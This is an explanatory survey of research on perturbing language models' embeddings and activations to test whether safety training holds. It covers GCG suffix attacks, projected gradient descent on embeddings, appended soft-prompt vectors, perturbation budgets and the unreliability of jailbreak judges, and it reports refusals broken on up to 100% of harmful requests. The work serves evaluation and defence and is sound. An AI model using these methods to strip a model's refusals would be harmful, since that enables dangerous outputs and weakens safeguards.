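# Robustness of safety training to perturbations in a language model's embedding space

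## Embeddings, safety training and adversarial inputs

Before processing text, a language model converts each word or word fragment into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers can test safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, by perturbing these embeddings directly instead of changing the words. A model that refuses a request in plain text will often comply once someone has perturbed the embeddings. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type.

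### From text to vectors

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up that number in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token. The row is the token's embedding, and the model learned its values during training. Vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and embeddings have 768 to 8,192 numbers, according to Guha's *Representational Capacity* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with a larger vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and embeddings of 2,880 numbers, so each embedding matrix has about 579 million entries.

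A twenty-token question to one of these models therefore becomes a block of 20 rows and 2,880 columns, or 57,600 numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) stress in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that the model's response depends on this block and not on the tokens it came from, so anyone who can write to the block can give the model inputs that no sentence would produce.

A point picked at random from the embedding space will practically never be a token's embedding. The 201,088 token embeddings are isolated points in a space of 2,880 dimensions. Even if each coordinate could take only two values, that space would contain 2^2880 points, a number with 867 digits, and real coordinates can take far more than two values.

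The tokens also tend to point in very different directions. A common measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *LLaCO* (2026) measured eight models and found that between 94.8% and 99.9% of token pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero. Guha found the same pattern in many models, with two exceptions. Variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" are close together, and in one group of generally smaller models, the average pair of tokens points in noticeably similar directions. Nearly all the models in that group use the same matrix for reading tokens in and writing them out.

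Almost no point in embedding space is a token's embedding, but every point has a nearest token. The points closer to one token's embedding than to any other's form that token's nearest-token cell. Models don't treat all points in a cell alike, so their answers can depend on differences that disappear when the embeddings are converted back to text. Saglam and Kalogerias took prompts that drew harmful answers from five safety-trained models and adjusted the embeddings until a moderation classifier stopped flagging the answers. This worked for nearly every prompt, and every adjusted embedding was still nearest to its original token, so the text of the prompt was unchanged. They used the effect as a defence.

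### Safety training and refusal

After its initial training on web text, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, using example answers, human ratings of its answers, or pairs of better and worse answers, until it follows instructions and refuses requests that break the developer's rules. For several years the standard aim was a plain refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

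*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, gives an example of how brittle refusal training can be. Refusal-trained o3 was asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a fireworks compound from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asked for the same facts. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to scoring each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplying the two scores, so that training depends more on what the answer contains and less on what the user seems to intend. Embedding attacks on chat models began before this change, against models with refusal training.

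A tester who had tried only the second wording would have recorded a pass, which is one reason to be careful with refusals as evidence. Another is that a model picks its words partly at random, so one refusal doesn't show how likely the model is to refuse the same prompt again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a prompt in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They found many prompts for which that chance was below 1% but above zero, including some that nearly always drew a refusal.

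The chance of seeing at least one harmful answer across n prompts, with one answer each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th prompt. Suppose every prompt has a chance of one in ten thousand. A test of 1,000 prompts will then come back clean about nine times in ten, while 100,000 prompts in real use will almost certainly produce a failure. As Jones and colleagues point out, test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts and deployed models handle billions a day.

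A model can also be close to complying in the sense that a slightly different input, rather than a different random sample, might make compliance the likely answer. Developers have little control over this because the training rewards refusals without determining how the network produces them, a point *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes about the standard methods in general. One known weakness is that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes models that look safe in testing but lose that safety as soon as anything makes them begin with something other than a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this weakness as normal in current models. In experiments in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), noise in a model's weights or internal activations was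 enough to weaken standard safety training, as was the rounding that developers use to shrink models. A list of refused prompts does not show any of these weaknesses.

### Adversarial examples

The method for finding such nearby failures comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. If x is the picture as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, f the classifier and l the wrong label, the problem is to

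minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of the change r. Inputs altered in this way to cause an error are called adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, too small to see. The network labelled every altered picture in the paper's illustration an ostrich.

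Random changes are much less harmful than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half right. With adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size, it got none right. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture seldom hits, so a network can pass a very large number of ordinary tests and still fail on inputs very close to the ones it passed.

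Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why tiny changes to a model's inputs can greatly change its output. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so if an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the unit's output moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. If the attacker can change each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to change every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This moves the output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

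The same reasoning gives a fast attack. The gradient is the rate at which the network's error changes as each input number increases, and a single backward pass computes it for all of them. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of its test images. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed such images into the training data, which is called adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left it between 86% and 91%.

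Those digit images have 784 pixels, while the embeddings of the twenty-token prompt above contain 57,600 numbers. To the extent that a language model behaves linearly around its inputs, an attacker who can adjust embeddings can combine many small changes into a large effect on the model's output.

### Why gradients work poorly on text

Following a gradient works on an image because a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel, but text can't be changed in such small steps. The gradient may indicate that a token's embedding should shift slightly, but no token has the shifted embedding. Most tokens lie far from one another, so the nearest token is usually the one the search started from. An attacker therefore has to search over combinations of tokens, and with the gpt-oss vocabulary there are about 10^106 ways to fill a twenty-token suffix.

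Early attempts to automate text attacks on chat models mostly failed for this reason. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing methods on Vicuna, a chat model with some safety tuning. They got toxic output in at most 8% of cases, compared with up to 84% on the older, untuned GPT-2. The attacks also failed on test cases where a brute-force search had guaranteed that a successful input existed, so the low success rates on Vicuna are better evidence that the attacks were weak than that the model was robust.

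Carlini and colleagues found models that accept images much easier to attack than text-only models. Such a model converts an image into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings and processes them alongside the text, so an attacker can make continuous changes to the language model's input by adjusting pixels. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would be equally successful.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". At each step, it uses gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best. GCG is now the standard text attack for anyone with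 white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. *Claudini* (2026) notes that this family of attacks is commonly called "GCG-style".

Attacks like GCG do not succeed against every model. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that smaller models were still vulnerable to attacks of this type, while larger ones resisted them within the limited computing power available for the study. A single GCG attack can also take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, as Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. When a large model withstands an attack, it is therefore unclear whether the model is robust or the search stopped too early.

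### Embedding perturbations before and after chatbots

Perturbing the embeddings avoids the search problem because embeddings are continuous, as pixel values are. Language researchers were already perturbing embeddings years before chatbots, for a different purpose. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) introduced adversarial training to text classifiers, and two later methods extended it to BERT-era models, which researchers fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

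Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, searched during training for small changes to the word embeddings that would most increase the classifier's error, and trained it to give the right label anyway. Their explicit goal was better accuracy on ordinary sentences, not security. One BERT model's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. Even this modest gain was a little surprising, since adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a penalty whenever a small shift in the embeddings changed the classifier's output, mainly to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. On one small dataset, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. FreeLB is still used occasionally, though the system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) dropped it when training its larger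 model because of the extra computation.

Zhu and colleagues remarked in passing that their adversary was "strictly stronger" than one limited to text, because it could make changes that no choice of words would produce. They cared about accuracy on real sentences and could measure it directly, so it did not matter whether the perturbed inputs meant anything.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) proposed attacking the embeddings of chat models to test whether safety training would hold. They kept GCG's goal of making the model begin its reply affirmatively, but adjusted all the chosen embeddings at once, with no limit on how far they could move. The attack succeeded quickly, and the resulting embeddings didn't correspond to any words.

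### Typing to a model and holding its weights

Whether someone can carry out such an attack depends on how they access the model. Users of a hosted chatbot send text, which the company's software converts into embeddings, and they normally can't submit vectors themselves. Someone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model does the conversion on their own machine and can change any value in the embeddings.

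GCG falls between the two. The attacker needs a model's weights to find the suffix, but the suffix is text, so it can be entered into other models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and then tried them on hosted ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. A perturbed embedding can't be transferred this way because it has no text form and belongs to one model's embedding space, and as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, other models have different embedding spaces.

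Resistance to embedding attacks blocks only one of several methods available to someone who has a model's weights. OpenAI warns in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models until they stop refusing, and that the company could not then add safeguards or withdraw access.

The test can still be useful for a hosted model, because there are two reasons to look for adversarial inputs. Carlini and colleagues distinguish stopping real attackers from learning a system's worst-case behaviour. They give the example of a self-driving car, whose response to the worst possible situation is worth studying even if nobody would ever try to cause a crash. Someone who only wants to stop attackers can reasonably ignore vectors that no user can send, but someone studying worst-case behaviour has to decide whether to include them.

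Researchers disagree about what a failure under perturbed embeddings shows about safety training. Some think it exposes an existing weakness that text attacks were too imprecise to find. Critics reply that an attacker with so much freedom over the input could make almost any model say almost anything, so the failure shows very little. A more practical group leaves the diagnosis open and asks whether training a model to withstand these perturbations also makes it more resistant to text attacks.

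## How embedding perturbations are found, limited and measured

Researchers on all sides of this disagreement use much the same search method. They start with a harmful request and a harmful reply, then search for changes to the request's embeddings that make the model more likely to give that reply. They differ in which vectors they change, how far they let the vectors move and how they score the model's answers. These choices can change the reported success rate by tens of percentage points.

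### The bounded problem

Research on defences usually puts a limit, or budget, on the size of the perturbation. Suppose the prompt has n tokens v₁, …, vₙ, and E(vᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th token. Xhonneux and colleagues add a separate change δᵢ to each embedding and require every change to have a length of at most ε. If y is the harmful reply and p is the probability the model gives it, the problem is to

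minimise −log p(y | E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

The loss is −log p, which is zero when the model is certain to give the reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. To compute it, a researcher feeds in the prompt and the reply together, reads off the probability of each reply token given everything before it, and adds up the negative logarithms, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

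The search looks for a perturbation that makes the model give one particular harmful reply. The BERT-era methods raised the classifier's error on the correct answer without choosing which wrong answer would replace it. With a chat model, that approach might only swap one refusal for another. However, targeting a single harmful reply may miss perturbations that make the model comply in different words. Xhonneux and colleagues mention making the safe reply less likely as an alternative, but leave it for future work.

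### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve the bounded problem is projected gradient descent, which alternates between lowering the loss and bringing the perturbation back within budget:

1. Start with no change at all, or with a small random one.
2. Run the model on the perturbed prompt followed by the harmful reply, and compute the loss.
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss for every coordinate of every embedding. The model's weights stay fixed.
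4. Move every δᵢ a short way in a direction that lowers the loss.
5. Measure each δᵢ. If it is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a set number of rounds. Then let the model answer the perturbed prompt freely, and judge the answer.

Xhonneux and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient in step 4, as in the fast image attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, so every coordinate moves up or down by the same amount α. With gᵢ as the gradient for the i-th embedding, one round is

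δᵢ ← P(δᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ)),

where P leaves a vector alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖. The projection comes after every step because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the researcher computed it. If the search wandered far outside the ball and returned only at the end, most of its gradients would describe inputs it could not use.

Gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most effective perturbation, so a failed search, like a failed GCG attack, doesn't prove that the model is robust. A successful search does prove that a harmful perturbation of that size exists.

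A latent perturbation applies the same mathematics deeper in the network. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) add δ to the model's internal activations after a chosen layer and run only the remaining layers. They count the embeddings as layer 0, so an embedding perturbation is a latent perturbation applied before any layer has run.

The backward pass requires access to the model's weights. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided it by estimating the gradient from ordinary runs of the model. They added Gaussian noise U to all the embeddings X, with a small scale μ, and checked how much the moderation score Φ of the answer changed. The estimate is the average over several noise samples of

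[(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] · U.

The search moves towards noise that raises the score and away from noise that lowers it. This worked well for making harmful answers safer, but the reverse search, for making safe answers harmful, failed. The paper gives two possible explanations. Safety training may surround ordinary prompts with a broad region of refusals, or the safe answers may all have scored so close to zero that the differences contained no usable signal. If the signal was missing, the failure is little evidence of what an attacker with exact gradients could do.

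### Appended vectors and unbounded searches

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, leave the request's own embeddings alone and append a few extra vectors z₁, …, zₖ, which the search can set to anything:

minimise −log p(y | E(v₁), …, E(vₙ), z₁, …, zₖ).

The size of the perturbation is not limited, so no projection step is needed. The researchers wanted to know the model's worst-case behaviour and saw no reason to restrict the search. They did not perturb the request itself because the search might overfit, producing the target reply but making the text after it worse. An unlimited perturbation could also turn the request into a different one, making the model's answer hard to interpret.

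Appended vectors have no original position, so there is no distance to report. Researchers can report the number of vectors instead, but it is a poor guide to the strength of the attack. Schwinn and colleagues found that extra vectors helped the attack against Llama 2. Against Vicuna, the success rate of one set of vectors shared across all requests fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew. Each vector adds thousands of adjustable numbers, which should make more outcomes reachable, so the fall probably reflects a harder search rather than a safer model.

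In what Schwinn and colleagues call a universal attack, one set of vectors is shared across many requests and chosen to minimise the average loss over them. An individual attack fits new vectors to each request, so it can succeed by steering the model towards one particular reply. Because a universal attack has to work across requests, the researchers also tested universal attacks on requests they had kept out of the search.

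A successful bounded search finds a failure within a known distance of a real prompt. Without a bound, success shows only that some input produces the reply, and that input might be far from anything the model was trained on.

### How large is a perturbation?

The two common measures of length are the L2 norm and the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two norms of the same vector can differ greatly.

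The limit ε on a perturbation's size can only be interpreted if the researcher states which norm it applies to. For example, a model might have embeddings with 4,096 dimensions and an L2 norm of 1, with ε set to 0.05. If ε limits the L2 norm, a perturbation spread evenly over all the coordinates can change each one by at most 0.05/√4096, or about 0.00078. If ε limits the L∞ norm, every coordinate can change by 0.05, and the perturbation's L2 norm can reach 0.05 × 64 = 3.2, more than three times that of the embedding itself.

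A budget should also be judged relative to the length of the model's embeddings, because some models have much longer embeddings than others. Xhonneux and colleagues set their L2 budgets at between 5% and 10% of each model's average embedding norm, so the example above is at the lower end of their range. For latent perturbations, Jiang and colleagues mainly use L∞ budgets of between 0.05% and 0.5% of the largest activation coordinate in the prompt. These percentages are not comparable with those of Xhonneux and colleagues. If a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, 0.5% of the largest may be a substantial change to a typical one.

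Descriptions such as "small" can mislead for the same reason. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the random vectors it adds to activations as small, but it rescales each vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it modifies. Vectors with the same number of coordinates, mean and standard deviation have the same L2 norm, so each perturbation is as long as the original activation. Its relative size is 100%, compared with 5% in the worked example.

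In high dimensions, two perturbations of the same length can have very different effects depending on their direction. Suppose a researcher replaces the directed push in the example with Gaussian noise of the same typical length, 0.05. Each coordinate of the noise then has a standard deviation σ of 0.05/64, or about 0.00078, and so does the noise's component along any fixed direction. Along the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the noise therefore typically moves the embedding by about 0.00078, while the directed push moves it by 0.05, 64 times as far.

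The gap widens with 20 tokens. Both kinds of perturbation then have a total L2 norm of 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. The directed perturbation can point entirely along the best direction for the whole prompt, but the noise still has a typical component of only 0.00078 along that direction.

| 4,096 dimensions, embedding norm 1, ε = 0.05 | Directed push | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 length for one token | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
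| Movement along the best direction, one token | 0.05 | typically 0.00078 |
| L2 length over 20 tokens | 0.22 | about 0.22 |
| Movement along the best direction, 20 tokens | 0.22 | typically 0.00078 |

The ratio in the bottom row is about 286, the square root of the 81,920 coordinates in the prompt. The figure of 0.22 assumes that the loss is about equally sensitive to every token, so that the best direction uses each token's full budget. The arithmetic also assumes that the loss is linear around the prompt. In real models the loss is curved, so the measured advantage of a directed perturbation may be larger or smaller, but a model that withstands noise of a given length could easily fail under a directed perturbation of the same length or shorter.

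Cosine similarity measures how far a perturbation turns an embedding. In the example, a push of 0.05 can turn the embedding by at most 2.9 degrees, which leaves its cosine with the original at 0.9987 or higher. Saglam and Kalogerias use a cosine limit instead of a length limit. Whenever the cosine with the original embeddings falls below a threshold, they project the new embeddings back to the threshold. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so doubling an embedding leaves its cosine with the original at 1, even though the embedding has moved by its own length.

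A researcher can also check whether the perturbed embedding is still closer to its original token's embedding than to any other token's. It always is if the perturbation is shorter than half the distance from the original embedding to the nearest other token's embedding, because a perturbation that short can't reach a point equally far from the two embeddings.

Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so the midpoint is 0.71 from each, 14 times the example's budget of ε = 0.05. Within that budget, an embedding could leave its cell only if another token's embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.995 with the original. Except for such near-duplicates, the perturbed prompt would still convert back to the original text. Replacing one token with another usually requires a move of about 1.41, so the budget also rules out nearly every token substitution, and a bounded search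 of this kind typically covers none of the inputs that a text attack would try.

There is a similar gap in BERT-tiny, a small model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the L∞ distance from each of the model's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour. The median is 0.106 and the smallest is 0.030, while the paper's perturbation budgets are only 0.001 to 0.002. But knowing that a perturbation stays in the cell does little to predict whether the model's behaviour will change, as the defence of Saglam and Kalogerias showed.

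### What changes in the model's answers

The most common measure is the attack success rate at a fixed budget ε, which is the share of harmful requests for which the search finds a perturbation within that budget that produces a harmful answer. This rate needs to be compared with the success rate without any perturbation, since some models comply with some harmful requests anyway. It also needs to be compared with the success rate under random perturbations with the same budget, to distinguish a weakness in particular directions from a general sensitivity to perturbation.

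Jiang and colleagues draw their random control perturbations uniformly from the ball that limits the directed search, so both kinds of perturbation have the same limit but may differ in length. Under an L∞ limit, a uniform draw has about 58% of the L2 length of a perturbation that reaches the limit on every coordinate.

The smallest successful perturbation for a prompt is the least ‖δ‖ that produces a harmful answer, the same quantity that Szegedy and colleagues sought for images. It shows how close each prompt is to failing, whereas a success rate at one budget only shows how many prompts failed. A researcher can estimate it by repeating the search with larger and larger budgets. The result is an upper bound, because a better search might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation. Some prompts may not fail at any budget tried, and averaging only the others would leave out the model's strongest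 refusals. A median over all prompts or a curve of success rate against budget includes them.

Gu and colleagues measure how much a perturbation lowers the likelihood of the model's original reply. For a reply with tokens y₁, y₂, … to a prompt x, they compute the negative log-likelihood

L(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with and without the perturbation. A rise means that the perturbation has made the original reply less likely. The measure needs no harmful target and no judge, and it registers changes too small to alter the reply.

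This quantity can rise without a safety failure. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and a perturbation lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.8. The whole refusal becomes about ten times less likely, but each token is still the most likely choice, so a model that always picks the most likely token would refuse in the same words. The lost probability might also go to a differently worded refusal or to nonsense.

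Latent perturbations bring in a further choice, the layer. Gu and colleagues compute the success rate separately at each layer and report the highest, which is the success rate at the weakest layer. They also report the share of prompts on which the attack succeeds at one or more layers. If Aᵢ(l) is 1 when the attack on prompt i succeeds at layer l and 0 otherwise, the two measures over N prompts are

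weakest layer: maxₗ (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ(l)

any layer: (1/N) Σᵢ maxₗ Aᵢ(l).

The measured success rate depends heavily on whether the maximum over layers is taken before or after averaging over prompts. For the safety-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, random perturbations succeeded on 45% of prompts at the weakest layer and on 89% when success at any layer counted. The first figure applies to an attacker who must choose one layer in advance, and the second to an attacker who can try all 28 and keep the best answer.

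In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, the later version of this work, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the weakest layer changes after robustness training. A tester who attacks only the original weakest layer may therefore conclude that the defence removed the weakness when it has moved to another layer.

Jiang and colleagues combine harm and perturbation size in one number, the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). Let S be a harmlessness score, higher for safer answers, which comes from a separate model trained to rate answers. If y is the model's ordinary answer to prompt x and y′ is its answer after a perturbation δ at layer ℓ, then

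LVS_ℓ(x) = [S(y) − S(y′)]₊ / (log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + ξ), with ξ = 10⁻⁴.

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so a perturbation that makes the answer safer scores zero. The logarithm keeps a few very long perturbations from dominating the results, and ξ prevents division by a number close to zero. Jiang and colleagues summarise a dataset by its median over prompts, which a few extreme answers can't distort, and estimate the median's uncertainty by resampling.

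A model that already answers harmful requests has an LVS close to zero because perturbations cannot make it much less safe. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the LVS alongside the model's unperturbed scores and attack success rate.

The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If an answer loses one point of harmlessness, the LVS is about 20 for a perturbation of length 0.05 but about 0.56 for one of length 5, even if each perturbation is 5% as long as the vector it modifies. Jiang and colleagues found that their scores peaked at the embedding layer and dismissed the peak as an artefact unrelated to the weakness they were studying. Embeddings are smaller than later activations, which may partly explain the peak. Their main result mostly avoids this problem because it compares two versions of a model at the same layer.

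### What counts as a success

An attack's success rate also depends on how harmful answers are identified. The simplest method is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and count the attack as successful if there are none. Schwinn and colleagues used this method but acknowledged that it wrongly counts a harmful answer containing an apology as a refusal and nonsense without one as a success. They added a classifier that rates how toxic each answer is.

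*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested a version of this method that checks only how a reply begins. On a set of human-labelled replies, the method counted every incoherent one as a successful attack. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent warned parents about the danger instead. The method recorded a success because the warning didn't open with a standard refusal.

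Incoherent answers are a particular concern with embedding perturbations, which can damage a model's ability to write as well as its refusals. Gu and colleagues rescaled their perturbations partly because the model could otherwise produce degenerate text. Schwinn and colleagues, however, found that answers had lower perplexity with their appended vectors than without the attack, meaning that the text was more predictable to a language model. This is evidence that the answers weren't garbled, although repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

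Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, either an ordinary chat model instructed to grade the answer or a classifier trained for the task. In the tests by Davis and colleagues, chat models recognised all the incoherent replies but missed, on average, 62% of the replies that gave substantive harmful help. When the researchers changed only the judge in an evaluation of one GCG-style text attack, the reported success rate went from 6% to 88%. Some of that difference may come from the attack itself, because the judge took part in the attack and the researchers reran it for each judge.

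*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both types of judge with human labels on 596 replies. A widely used trained classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark caught 97% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three chat models had similar or better precision, at 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 65% down to 6%, and a judge with 6% recall would make almost any model look safe.

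Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. A reported 50% would become about 42% with the HarmBench classifier. The correction works only if precision stays the same, and precision falls when real successes are rare. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. If that rate held for a model that never gave a harmful answer, the reported success rate would be 16% and the corrected rate 13%, instead of zero. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than the harmless replies in Gao's sample, so the error would be smaller in practice, but the correction is least reliable for the most robust models.

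The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same classifier and three other judges on answers to text attacks, and found accuracy only slightly above chance. The human labellers in that study saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the easy refusals that raise accuracy in ordinary use. The sample is still a fair test of how well judges separate real successes from apparent ones. None of the attacks perturbed embeddings, so the judges' error could be larger or smaller on embedding attacks.

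Chat-model judges can score an attack as successful when the answer agrees to help but says nothing useful. In one of Davis and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. It replied "Certainly" and explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, which the judge scored as a success. Embedding searches may be prone to such results, since a search that targets only an agreeable opening does not optimize what comes after it. Judges can also misclassify harmful answers as safe. When Gao placed a single sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers, the chat-model judges changed their verdict to safe in 39% to 88% of cases.

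The measured success rate depends on the number of attempts counted as well as on the judge. Each round of a search produces a new perturbation, and the model can answer under each one. For individual attacks on Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues report a success rate of 68.5% when they score only the answer from the first round that triggers the target reply, and 100% when they count a harmful answer from any round.

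Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. Their analysis concerns attacks made through prompts, but it applies equally to embedding perturbations. Whether to report the success rate for a single attempt or for the best of many depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get, but a comparison has to use the same number on both sides.

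Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and a researcher perturbs each of 28 layers in turn and counts a success at any of them. If the errors were independent, the researcher would count a success on 43% of prompts even if the model never gave a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in a text attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison of attacks, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

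## The view that embedding tests expose failures text tests miss

Someone who tests a model with text tries a number of prompts and notes the worst answers. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that this gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, since nobody can try every prompt and an untried one might draw a worse answer. They recommend testing models with attacks stronger than those expected in use, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times their expected load. Their attacks include perturbed embeddings, perturbed activations and short bouts of fine-tuning.

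One argument for including embeddings is coverage. Every text is also a sequence of embeddings, so a search over all embeddings includes everything that a text of the same length could do. If H(x) is the harmfulness of the model's answer to an input x, then

max H over tested texts ≤ max H over all texts ≤ max H over all embeddings.

A text test measures the left-hand quantity, while the safety of a hosted chatbot depends on the middle one. If a tester could show that the right-hand quantity was low, that would also show that no text attack of that length could succeed. The forum post *Soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* argues that if a large set of optimised vectors can't make a model misbehave, people typing into a chat window will find it very hard too. A footnote adds that a failed search is no guarantee.

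The other argument is that a perturbation test can help show how close a model was to complying when it refused, which the refusal alone doesn't reveal. The forum post proposes measuring the distance to a behaviour by the number of optimised vectors needed to produce it. In one test, the post's author searched for vectors that would make the chat version of TinyLlama, a small open model, predict ordinary web text better, as it had before its chat training. Sixteen vectors lowered its prediction loss from 2.334 to 2.296, and 64 vectors lowered it only slightly more, to 2.294. The author concluded that it takes little to make such a model drop its assistant character.

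Assessing coverage calls for an unbounded search, while assessing nearness calls for a bounded one. Schwinn and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence from unbounded searches, and Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence from bounded ones.

### Breaking refusals with unbounded searches

In their February 2024 preprint, Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters with 520 harmful requests. They appended 1, 5 or 20 optimised vectors to each request and scored the model's answer at 20 points during the optimisation. If an attack counts as successful when any of those answers is harmful, the best setting for each model succeeded on 99.4% to 100% of requests.

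These figures are less impressive than they look. One of the four models, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model with no refusal training, and another, LlamaGuard, is a classifier for flagging unsafe conversations. Llama 2 was harder to attack. A single vector succeeded on 89.4% of requests, and reaching 100% took 20 vectors. On the stricter count, which includes only the first answer after the search triggers the target phrase, success ranged from 53.8% with one vector to 68.5% with 20. The researchers also generated the scored answers as continuations of the target phrase. Since safety training often affects little beyond an answer's opening, that phrase may explain some of the success that the preprint attributes to the vectors.

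The version that Schwinn and colleagues published later in 2024 is stronger evidence. It used the HarmBench classifier instead of a search for refusal phrases, and added two models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. Embedding attacks succeeded on 100% of requests for every model, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. An attack again counted as successful if it worked at any of 20 points.

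Three automated text attacks, including GCG, did much worse on the better-defended models. The best of them succeeded on 34.5% of requests for Llama 2 and 23.3% for Mistral with circuit breakers, and none succeeded on any request for Llama 3 with circuit breakers. A fourth text attack matched the embedding attack's 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, but it needs a handwritten template for each model, and none existed for the circuit-breaker models.

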